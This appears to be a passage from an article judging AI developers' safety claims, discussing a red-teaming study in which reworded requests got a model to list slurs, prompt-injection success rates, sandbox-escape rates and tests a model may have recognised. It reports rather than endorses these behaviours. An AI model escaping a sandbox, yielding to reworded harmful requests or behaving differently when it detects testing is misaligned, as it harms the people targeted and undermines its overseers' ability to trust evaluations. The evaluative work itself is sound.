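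Nineteen failures among 1,836 altered requests is about 1%, roughly what we would expect from a model with a 99% refusal rate, so a headline that most of the claims had failed would be misleading. One counterexample disproves the claim that a model refuses requests for violent threats, but not the claim that it refuses 99% of them. People checked only the cases the graders flagged, so some failures may have been missed. The team also wrote its variants without looking at the models' answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who adapt their requests to those answers.

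Some of the contradictions depend on how one reads the card. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of questions designed to reveal social bias. It wrote that the model sometimes declined to answer when it had enough information, and that this made the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues found that, in all five runs, the model refused to list slurs against black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans when the wording changed. They counted this as a counterexample to Anthropic's statement.

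The inconsistency is real, and a developer should want to fix it. But Anthropic was describing the model's answers on one benchmark, and a request for slurs is a different kind of test. Someone who read the sentence outside its section could still take it as a general promise about the model. Anthropic could have prevented this by adding "on this benchmark".

The study's method is useful to developers before they publish a system card. A company could list its claims, mark the ones customers could test, and try several hundred rewordings of each relevant request. If it found a counterexample to "the model refuses", it could publish a refusal rate instead.

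### Judging the claims

The judgments below assume that the companies and their testers reported their results accurately. A claim is "supported if narrowed" when the evidence supports a more limited statement than readers are likely to take from its wording. "Not assessable" means the public evidence is too limited, or the claim too vague, to decide.

| Claim | Judgment | Reason, or a wording that would work |
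|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models | Supported | Anthropic is reporting its own unfavourable result and has little reason to exaggerate it, though customers still need the rates |
| Fable 5.1 has no known critical-severity jailbreak | Supported if narrowed | "Our testers found none by September 1", with their skill, hours and methods |
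| At least one of 15 prompt injections works against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios | Supported | An outside company made the estimate, and the claim includes the number of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios | Supported if narrowed | "Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on our set of difficult requests", with both rates |
| GPT-6 Astra is the most aligned model in the world | Not assessable | Experts have no agreed measure of alignment, and better results than OpenAI's older models can't establish a lead over rivals |
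| Mythos 5.2 escapes sandboxes less often | Supported if narrowed | "Less often than Mythos 5 in our weakened sandbox"; the gap with Opus 5.5 is too small to advertise |
| Mythos 5.2 poses a low risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour | Not assessable | The rating depends on judgments without stated probabilities, a partly redacted argument and tests that the model may have recognised |
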